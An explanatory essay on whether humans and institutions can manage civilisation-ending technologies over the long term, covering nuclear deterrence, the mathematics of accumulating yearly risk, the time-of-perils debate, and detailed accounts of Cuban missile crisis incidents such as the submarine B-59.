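# Do Humans Have the Judgement to Manage Civilisation-Ending Technologies over the Long Term?

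## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Since the atomic bomb appeared in 1945, scientists, defence officials and philosophers have argued over whether humans have the judgement to live indefinitely with technologies that could end their civilisation. Judgement here means the ability of a person, group or institution to weigh evidence, uncertainty and consequences and to act well on them. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, which are the oldest of these technologies and have the longest record of crises. More recent writers ask the same question about engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence.

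The pessimistic answer is an argument with four premises:

1. Some technologies can end civilisation.
2. Those technologies, or at least the knowledge of how to build them, will stay in human hands indefinitely.
3. The people in charge of them misjudge at some rate.
4. Institutions do not bring that rate down to nearly zero and hold it there.
5. Therefore, given enough time, a catastrophe becomes likely.

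The conclusion requires only that the yearly risk (the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before) never falls below some fixed level above zero, because even a small risk adds up over centuries. It gives no date and does not assume that leaders are stupid or reckless. Nearly everyone accepts the third premise. The fourth is much harder to settle because "nearly zero" is a claim about quantity, and a person can agree that all leaders make mistakes and still think the safeguards are good enough.

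Writers on the subject often merge three claims that need separate evidence. The first is a psychological claim that individuals misjudge, especially when they are tired, frightened or badly informed. The second is about whether institutions catch those mistakes, which does not follow from the psychology. A rule that two officers must agree can make a system fairly safe even when the people in it are unreliable, and a bad alert procedure can make it dangerous even when they are sensible. The third is that, over generations, wisdom grows more slowly than power. This could be true even if today's arsenals were in safe hands, and the numbered argument does not need it, but it suggests that the problem may get worse.

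A group can correct one member's error and still make an error collectively. The first day of the Cuban missile crisis provides an example, which the engineer Martin Hellman recounts in a chapter on estimating the risk of nuclear war (Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). President John F. Kennedy remarked that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were as dangerous as if the United States had begun putting missiles in Turkey, and an adviser reminded him that it had done so. In Hellman's reading, the members of the group then talked themselves into seeing the two deployments as fundamentally different.

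### From Einstein to Ord

In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, asking for $200,000 for a campaign of public education. He wrote that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that the world was drifting towards catastrophe (New York Times, *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein*, 1946). He was raising money to change those modes of thinking, so he presumably believed that they could change. His conclusion was political, although the line on its own sounds like a verdict on human nature. He saw only one way out, a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war (Teaching Social Studies, *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*). The committee of scientists that he chaired wrote in January 1947 that narrow nationalism had no room for a force like atomic energy,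 and that control could come only through the understanding and insistence of the world's peoples (Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, 1947).

The astronomer Carl Sagan extended the idea to any species that invents technology. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planetary civilisations discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to alter their worlds. Some limit what they may do and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish. Sagan's phrase has since become the name for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period.

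Robert McNamara's version of the claim carries weight because he was the American secretary of defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. At 85 he told the film-maker Errol Morris, in an interview for the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003), that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". He gave two reasons. Commanders ordinarily learn from mistakes that kill thousands of people, but nuclear weapons allow no learning period, since one mistake destroys nations. And the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to war although, in his view, all three of them (Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro) were rational. Months before the crisis, in his "No Cities" speech of June 1962, he had warned that a war nobody could rationally start might still take place. According to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he told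 an audience at the university in 2004 that misinformation and misjudgement had distorted the decisions of all three governments. His later accounts rely on hindsight, and other members of Kennedy's circle remembered far less danger.

McNamara also sat on the Canberra Commission (1996), which the Australian government set up to propose steps towards abolishing nuclear weapons. The commission argued that it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them, by accident or by decision. A later international report, *A Comprehensive Action Agenda*, repeated the phrase and attributed the world's survival so far to sheer luck.

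The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest recent statement of the claim in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind". Wisdom here means maturity, coordination and foresight, and is partly institutional. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the present one, and expects it to rise further if power keeps growing faster than wisdom. He offers these figures as best guesses, open to revision.

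The comparison of wisdom with power is suggestive but hard to test, because wisdom, unlike explosive yield, has no unit of measurement. Ord himself lists counterevidence, such as the extension of moral concern to groups that earlier societies excluded and a growing refusal to accept violence. He thinks humanity will probably survive, because people can reduce the risks they create. He accepts the fourth premise of the numbered argument as a description of the present but denies that it must hold in the future.

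These authors also predict different things. The Canberra Commission predicted that someone would use a nuclear weapon, McNamara predicted the destruction of nations, and Ord is concerned with the loss of humanity's whole future. Evidence that someone will probably use a nuclear weapon may be only weak evidence that humanity will lose its whole future.

### How deterrence works, and who decides

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said that an aggressor must face the certainty of suicide, for its society as well as its armed forces. The threat is believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Each side therefore fears that the other will gain a first-strike capability. Strategists use this term for the ability to destroy an opponent's means of retaliation, not merely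 to attack first.

That fear creates the time pressure. Ord explains that long-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union destroy most of each other's missiles with about thirty minutes' warning, so both made many of their own ready to launch within ten minutes. This made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports of an attack before any warhead has landed. If the report is a false alarm, caused by a fault, a mistake or a misread event, the intended retaliation starts a nuclear war.

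In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike (Hellman, 2021). A launch requires no vote, although Congress must vote to declare war. McNamara's *Apocalypse Soon* (2005) describes the launch procedure from his years in office, which he judged had changed very little since. After a warning of an apparent missile attack, the commander of the strategic forces had two to three minutes to decide whether the warning was valid. The president had only part of the next ten minutes or so to think, because that time also had to cover settling on a recommendation, finding and briefing the president, a discussion with two or three advisers, and sending the decision with the codes to the launch sites.

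Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, likewise reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Less is publicly known about how many minutes the Russian president would have to decide. McNamara could only presume that Russia's arrangements resembled those of the United States.

Some of this haste may be avoidable. The American president also had the option of riding out the attack and deciding later, and McNamara wrote that American forces had for decades been strong enough to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. If so, deterrence does not require a decision in ten minutes, and the deadline comes from a choice about how to keep the missiles. The Canberra Commission proposed taking the forces off alert and storing warheads apart from missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, was wary.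 Schelling (2009) objected in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that separate storage gives an enemy more points to attack, and he feared that nobody had worked out how a hurried return to readiness would look to the other side in a crisis. Taking forces off alert may therefore reduce the risk of a hasty launch but add a risk that the other side misreads a return to readiness.

### The case for keeping the weapons

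James Schlesinger, secretary of defense under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, held the view that people most often contrast with McNamara's. In a 2009 interview, which RealClearWorld excerpted as *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009), he said that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". He compared the hope of abolition to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the interwar treaty that renounced war as an instrument of policy. He said that nuclear weapons were in use every day because they deterred enemies and reassured allies.

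Hellman treats McNamara and Schlesinger as rivals and uses the yearly risk that deterrence will fail to decide between them. He would accept a risk of one in a hundred million, but his own rough estimate is 1 percent, so he sides with McNamara. But strictly, both men could be right, because a country could need deterrence in perpetuity even if it will one day fail. Refuting Schlesinger requires showing that something else would be safer, not just that deterrence is dangerous.

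Schelling thought the advocates of abolition had skipped this step. He pointed out that nuclear weapons did not exist in 1939, and that a wartime government invented and used them within a few years. Now the knowledge exists, and the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. He expected that in a disarmed world a dozen or so governments would keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to strike first. Any serious crisis would start a race to rearm, and the winner could coerce the rest. He also thought the record since 1945 was good. By his count, nuclear powers had fought some eight wars against enemies without nuclear weapons and had not used theirs in any of them, which he credited partly to a strong taboo.

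This strengthens the second premise but weakens the usual remedy, abolition. Governments would keep the ability to make warheads after dismantling them, so people would still be managing a dangerous technology in another form. The Canberra Commission partly conceded this. It proposed disarming in phases, with inspection at each one, but admitted that no system of verification gives absolute certainty, so states would still have to make a political judgement about whether the assurance was sufficient.

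### Would a nuclear war be an existential catastrophe?

Some of the argument's proponents have taken the first premise for granted. The Canberra Commission wrote that nuclear weapons alone can destroy all life on earth, and *A Comprehensive Action Agenda* made much the same claim. Ord, who worries about extinction more than most, calls it "a large and needless exaggeration" to equate the chance of nuclear war with the chance of the end of humanity. One has to multiply the chance of war by the chance that it would do irrecoverable damage, which he considers far from certain. The risk also depends heavily on who fights. When Ord wrote, North Korea had less than 1 percent as many warheads as Russia or the United States, and he thought a war with it would be a terrible disaster but pose little threat to humanity's long-term potential. He thought most of the existential risk came from the American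 and Russian arsenals.

The main route from war to global disaster is nuclear winter, a hypothesis that Sagan and other scientists put forward in the 1980s. Smoke from burning cities rises above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. It blocks sunlight for years, so temperatures drop and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. A *Nature Food* study found that a global nuclear war could leave more than five billion people without enough food, as Gutierrez (2026) reported in *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*. For an autumn 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gave order-of-magnitude estimates. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, close to the population of the planet.

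Toon also warned that deaths from blast and burns are fairly easy to compute, but deaths from other causes are not. To predict the famine a war would cause, a modeller has to estimate the likely targets, how much there is to burn in them, whether it catches fire, how much smoke results, how high the smoke rises, how much of it rain removes, how the climate responds, and how crops respond to the climate. An error at any step carries through to the estimated death toll.

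The most authoritative recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), reached a similar view of the uncertainty. The US Congress authorised the review in 2021. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, and left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage of the causal chain, and recommended that US agencies run coordinated comparisons of the models. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported, in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, that the advice at the launch was to study the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less. Ross (2025), in the subtitle of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

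The harm from a nuclear war could be greater or smaller than estimated, and even a small war could do more damage than its size suggests. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on climate modelling that Zhihong Zhuo presented in May 2026. The modelling indicates that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds that food, water, power and finance are so tightly linked that even a limited exchange could bring down systems far from any blast.

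Even if all five billion people in the *Nature Food* estimate died, which would be by far the worst event in history, well over two billion would remain, about as many as were alive in the middle of the twentieth century. Climate models don't show whether the survivors could rebuild. A large nuclear war could plausibly end civilisation as it now exists. It could also end humanity or permanently prevent recovery, but this is unproven.

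The nuclear record is direct evidence of how people and institutions handle a grave danger, but only indirect evidence about extinction. To judge how likely a crisis or false alarm was to end in existential catastrophe, we also need to estimate the chance that it would have grown into a large war and the chance that such a war would have done permanent damage. Historians can argue about the first from documents and testimony, but we have only models for the second.

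## Why does repeated exposure matter when the yearly risk is small?

As Hellman points out, a probability of nuclear war is meaningless without a time period. The same danger can have a small probability over the next year and a much larger one over a lifetime. The pessimistic argument needs to infer the larger probability from the smaller one, which is simple to do.

Call the yearly risk p. The chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is 1 − p. To get through two years, people must survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the catastrophe has happened at least once is the remainder:

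1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to an 85-year life and a 500-year period. The last column gives the time it takes for the catastrophe to become more likely than not.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 85 years | Chance within 500 years | Years until the chance passes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 8 percent | 39 percent | 693 |
| One third of 1 percent | 25 percent | 81 percent | 208 |
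| 1 percent | 57 percent | over 99 percent | 69 |
| 3 percent | 92 percent | over 99.99 percent | 23 |

It is harder to determine where the real risk of nuclear war falls in this range. But even the top row is worrying, which is why the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn tells audiences that a one-in-a-thousand chance each year adds up over the long term (*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2026).

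Nobody can tell these rows apart from the experience of a single year, because in all of them the most likely outcome by far is that nothing happens. A leader who runs a 1 percent yearly risk for a four-year term has a 96 percent chance of leaving office without a war, and will probably conclude that the policy worked. The chance that twenty such leaders in succession all avoid war is 45 percent.

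### Risk that comes in bursts

The formula assumes the same risk every year, but the risk has plainly varied during the nuclear era. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk in 66 years of deterrence, although it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

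Risk still accumulates when it comes in bursts. If ordinary years are perfectly safe, a grave crisis comes on average once in thirty years, and each crisis has a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, then the average yearly risk is one in three hundred. The chance of war over 85 years is about 25 percent, as in the second row of the table. If almost all the danger comes from crises, long quiet stretches are poor evidence of safety, and efforts to reduce the risk should probably focus on crises. Bunn divides the path to nuclear use into steps, from peace to crisis, crisis to conflict, and conflict to nuclear use, and regards preventing crises as the key step.

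### When the risk falls

A steady trend in the risk matters much more than its unevenness. A changing risk can be summed over time to give a total, H, which statisticians call the cumulative hazard. The chance of survival is e^(−H). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of AI development, uses this form. In its reference scenario, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of log 4, or about 1.39.

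If the yearly risk stays at 1 percent, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit, and the chance of lasting 500 years is under 1 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls smoothly, halving every 50 years, H never exceeds about 0.72, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 49 percent. Most of the danger then falls on the people alive at the start, who face a 39 percent chance of catastrophe within 85 years.

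But a falling risk does not always prevent eventual disaster. Suppose the yearly risk takes 50 years to halve, then 100 years to halve again, then 200, and so on. It still falls towards zero, but each stage lasts twice as long as the one before at half the risk, so each adds the same amount to H. The chance of survival drops to about 10 percent after 5,000 years and keeps falling. People who reject the claim that disaster is inevitable therefore have to show that the yearly risk will fall fast enough, not just that it will fall.

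Some risks hardly accumulate with time. Writers on existential risk distinguish state risks, which people run for as long as they remain in a dangerous condition, from transition risks, which they run once when moving from one condition to another. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example of a state risk. The arrival of a powerful new technology may be mainly a transition risk. The distinction affects policy because moving slowly through a dangerous condition adds state risk, whereas in the 2026 model the risk of a step depends on how far the technology moves, not how fast.

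### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far treat p as a known number. Suppose instead that a person thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. To find the chance of surviving a century, the person should calculate it separately for each rate, which gives about 90 percent and 15 percent, and then average the results to get 53 percent. Putting the average risk of 1 percent into the formula wrongly gives 37 percent. Over 500 years, the correct figure is 30 percent, but using the average risk gives less than 1 percent.

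The gap arises because in most futures where people survive for a long time, the risk was low all along. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad's online summary of his work on this subject, compares the problem to forecasting a sports season. If a team expected to win 30 percent of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than the forecasters thought, rather than lucky night after night.

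Matthew Rendall uses the same reasoning in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Compounded over 10,000 years, that risk leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving, which Rendall finds much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern exaggerated the yearly risk at least tenfold. Someone who considers yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equally likely should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18 percent.

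Uncertainty about the yearly risk is limited comfort, though. In the first example, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk of catastrophe within a century is 85 percent. And if every rate a person considers possible is fixed and above zero, catastrophe still happens eventually. A person can think civilisation has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if they also think the risk might fall quickly towards zero and stay there.

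### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the best-known account of how that could happen. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) attributes it to Sagan, Ord and the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second was many times worse, and his followers usually explain this by the immense number of future lives that would be lost. Parfit later discussed the related idea that people now live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. Ord writes that "we cannot rely on luck forever", and says the task of the present age is to reach a condition of safety he calls existential security.

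On this hypothesis, the pessimists are right to be alarmed about the present, but their forecast is wrong. Thorstad uses Ord's own model in *High risk, low reward* to argue that the expected value of humanity's future depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. Let v be the value of a century of human life, and r the risk of extinction per century. If both stay constant, the expected value of humanity's future is v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries at a risk of 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent.

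Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, whatever r is. When r is high, the cut prevents more danger, but the future it saves is shorter because the survivors face the same risk in every later century. These two effects cancel exactly. Many philosophers believe both that the present risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than causes such as reducing poverty, but these beliefs conflict in this model.

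They are compatible if the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad computes the value of the same 10 percent cut when the risk is 20 percent per century during the perils. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1 percent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.01 percent but the perils last twenty centuries, the cut is worth 3 centuries. He compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has that chance on each day of a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

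So the period of danger must be short and the later risk must be tiny. Thorstad examined three reasons for expecting this and found none of them strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord treats it as a young agent that may acquire civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals do not improve. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why such growth should come soon or how it would cut the risk by so much. He tests this with unity. If all countries merged into a single state, a government that now answers to 5 percent of the world's population would answer to twenty times as many people, so reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each hold more than 15 percent, the factor would be less than seven. He thinks the hoped-for fall in risk would require an increase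 orders of magnitude larger. Growth in patience is also limited, because voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper argues that growing wealth could eventually reduce risk. In its model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety goods, H (a different H from the cumulative hazard), according to the formula δ·C^ε·H^(−β), where δ, ε and β are constants. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move labour and research into safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that pessimists worry mainly about new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects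 asteroids away from the earth could be used to deflect them towards it.

His other objection concerns human judgement. Aschenbrenner's result describes what a society would do if it allocated its resources optimally. But safety is a global public good, so each country prefers to let others pay for it, and election cycles and cognitive biases also discourage spending on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the result. In the newest version of the theory, released in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technological development as the source of risk and find that faster development can still lower the cumulative risk, partly by bringing safety technologies sooner. But its Kuznets curve still depends on a planner who becomes willing to pay for safety, and a sceptic about human judgement doubts that such a planner exists.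 Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2020 that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

Sagan held that every surviving civilisation must become spacefaring, since a disaster on one planet would then leave the others unharmed. Thorstad grants that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all causes. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could travel between planets, and settlements light years apart are many centuries in the future.

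In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall answers that not all settlements need to survive. Some would cut off contact for religious or moral reasons, or out of fear of these dangers, and a few isolated settlements would be enough for a long future. Commenters objected that early colonies would be fragile and dependent on the earth, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. I think space settlement could plausibly provide safety in the very long run but would provide little in the next few centuries, which are the ones that matter if the present risk is high.

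### How much does the hypothesis have to prove?

Thorstad's critics have mostly disputed where he places the burden of proof rather than his algebra. Some also object that his paper doesn't examine whether advanced AI could end the time of perils, a possibility many believers in the hypothesis rely on. Thorstad acknowledges this gap and says the question was too large for the paper. Rendall argues that a benign superintelligence might permanently suppress the other risks, and he puts the chance that something, whether AI or not, will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked how he chose those numbers, he said they were his subjective judgement.

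A commenter on Thorstad's summary listed further routes to safety, including cheap detection and sterilisation to counter engineered diseases, and local production that could regrow after a disruption. The commenter argued that a 50 percent chance of reaching a robust state is enough to make humanity's expected lifespan very long, and that Thorstad needs to be more than 99 percent sure that no such state is attainable.

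The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that if the stakes are high enough, even a 1 percent chance that the hypothesis is true makes them high in expectation, so calling the arguments for it inconclusive is not a sufficient objection. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, supposes a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10 percent chance that humanity would live to reach it after escaping one catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe is then a hundred times less valuable than if both were certain, but that reduction hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people.

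Thorstad replied in December 2025, in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, that 1 percent is not a modest default, because the versions of the hypothesis that support such enormous values combine several claims. They require that risk is now 10 or 20 percent per century, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will stay down for perhaps a million years or more. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, and most such scenarios deserve almost no credence. Yetter-Chappell answered that his own numbers were only illustrations, and that Thorstad's published paper had never argued that the probability was negligible. He has a point about the papers, since neither version rules out a 1 percent chance. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) called the hypothesis "probably false", and the later version says only that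 it is not well supported. But Thorstad is right that a number needs an argument, and so far both sides have supplied mostly intuitions.

Thorstad examines what follows if the present risk is high, but he has said that he does not count himself among the pessimists. By his standard, present efforts have astronomical value only if the risk falls by several orders of magnitude and stays down almost forever. That is far stricter than the standard that matters for managing dangerous technologies over the next few centuries. A twentyfold cut would fall far short of his standard. But if it lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.05 percent and lasted, the chance of getting through the next 500 years would rise from less than 1 percent to 78 percent.

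## What happened in the nuclear crises and false alarms?

If most of the risk comes in crises, it matters how close each one came to nuclear war. The only evidence is historical, and it is uneven. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 as cases of near nuclear use. Some are known from secret tapes of White House meetings, and others mainly from what a few sailors or officers remembered decades later.

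### Cuba: the week of secrecy

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His advisers, a group known as the ExComm, met with him in secret until 22 October. Early in the crisis most of the participants, including Kennedy, favoured bombing the missiles and then invading the island, according to Hellman, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended the same. Kennedy pressed newspapers to hold back their stories. With no public demand for action, he and some of his advisers came to see how dangerous an attack would be and settled on a naval blockade. An alternative speech had also been prepared for Kennedy, announcing that the air force had already destroyed the missile sites.

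The group's judgement improved when it had time, but it was still not very good. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, is scathing about the quality of the discussion. The advisers never systematically examined why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, and settled loosely on the idea that he wanted leverage over Berlin. They barely considered that he might be trying to catch up with a large American lead in long-range missiles. Nobody suggested that he might be protecting Cuba, although the United States had sponsored an invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before and had since run secret raids on the island. Morgan (2023), in a survey of the literature called *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that historians now rank those two motives first and have almost abandoned the Berlin explanation.

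The group also passed quickly over approaching Khrushchev in private. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, recommended this in a letter of 18 October. He argued that the United States could still turn to other means if diplomacy failed, whereas a public confrontation might lead to war. Bernstein found no sign that anybody in the ExComm pushed hard for a private approach.

Kennedy, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed that the Soviet missiles in Cuba did not really increase the military threat to the United States. But Kennedy had said in public that he would not allow them. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers on the first day of the crisis. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

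Politicians as well as generals pressed Kennedy to attack. Two hours before his televised speech on 22 October, he briefed leading members of Congress. Senator Richard Russell wanted him to assemble a force as quickly as possible and "clean out that situation". Senator William Fulbright argued that an invasion was less risky than a blockade, because an invasion would involve only the United States and Cuba, while stopping a Russian ship meant confronting Russia. Hellman quotes both men in his Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Fulbright's seemingly prudent argument did not account for weapons that nobody in the room knew about.

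### The battlefield weapons

Besides the missiles that the U-2 had photographed, Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on a battlefield. The political scientist Graham Allison writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (Foreign Affairs) that the Soviet commander on the island could have launched them without further codes or commands from Moscow. The American participants did not learn this until 1992. McNamara then said that an invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", and that the United States would have had to respond in kind.

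Sources disagree on whether the commander, General Issa Pliyev, was allowed to use these weapons. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let him do so if an American-led invasion had begun and he had lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures, and according to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, whom Hellman quotes, the chief of staff signed it but the defence minister did not. Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, states that the Soviet forces had authority to use their tactical weapons. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that Pliyev probably had no such authority. Moscow never sent him the draft, and from 22 October it repeatedly forbade him to use nuclear weapons without further approval.

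Radchenko's reading fits the documents better. But the prohibition was only an order, as coded locks that physically prevent unauthorised use did not become widespread until later. An American landing would therefore have left the decision to officers who had the weapons, were under attack and might have lost contact with Moscow. McNamara's "almost surely" goes beyond this evidence, since Pliyev might well have obeyed. Still, the people who advocated an invasion had in effect put the chance of nuclear use at zero, and it was a good deal higher.

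### The submarine B-59

The most famous incident of the crisis, on Saturday 27 October, is also one of the hardest to reconstruct. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba at the beginning of the month, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a private research organisation that gets government records released. On 24 October the US Navy set out a procedure for signalling submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department passed this on to Moscow, but the captains said in later interviews that they never received it.

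The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the submarine's radio interception team. Orlov describes American ships closing in and dropping charges beside the hull, which felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and officers on duty were fainting from the carbon dioxide. After about four hours, there was a much stronger explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to ready it, shouting that war might already have started up above. He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

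Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a conference in 1997, and he placed the danger at a different moment. In his talk, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, the submarine had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and fired their cannon past the boat. Arkhipov said that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive and, once under water, would have been sure that he was at war. He presented this as a hypothetical and did not mention his own part.

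In 2012 Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking it. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov, still above, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. Ketov's account also has nobody passing the order on to the torpedo officer.

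Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not witness what happened on the conning tower. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy draws on the accounts of two more of B-59's officers, Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko, who remembered Savitsky ordering his men to prepare the torpedo, then changing his mind and agreeing to surface. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts and found many contradictions. He concluded that no participant should be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful ending was not due to luck.

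In most of the testimony, an exhausted captain, cut off from Moscow, believed for a time that the war might have begun and moved to use his nuclear weapon. The witnesses disagree about when this happened, how far the order got and who stopped it. The commanders' report on the voyage, which they drafted that December, does not mention any such incident on B-59. The incident may have been minor, or the commanders may have been hiding it, as the Archive's researchers think.

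Hellman suggests that a 25 percent chance of B-59 using the torpedo would not be unreasonable if the reports are correct, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. This is a very rough way to estimate a probability. Radchenko quotes another historian who thought the chance that Savitsky's actions would have led to nuclear war was "exceedingly small". This need not contradict Hellman's figure, because the torpedo could have been fired without starting a nuclear war. Relating the two estimates requires a judgement about how Kennedy would have responded to the nuclear destruction of American warships, and the submariners' memories don't help with that.

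### Two spy planes

On the same Saturday, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed the pilot. Officers on the island made the decision under time pressure, without Moscow's authorisation. Pliyev would have faced the same time pressure in an invasion. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy put off deciding whether to retaliate, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

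Another U-2, on a routine flight to collect air samples near Alaska, strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. Soviet fighters went after it, and American fighters took off to help it home. Because American forces were on a raised alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, and a pilot could have fired one on his own. The two sides' fighters never met. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

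Kennedy chose how to respond to the plane shot down over Cuba, but the danger over Siberia had passed before he could act. Bernstein adds two other incidents that the president did not control: commanders ordered a high-level nuclear alert over an open communications system, and a test crew in California launched a long-range missile that Soviet agents could have mistaken for the start of an attack. In Bernstein's view, the ExComm had planned all week as if organisations would not make such mistakes.

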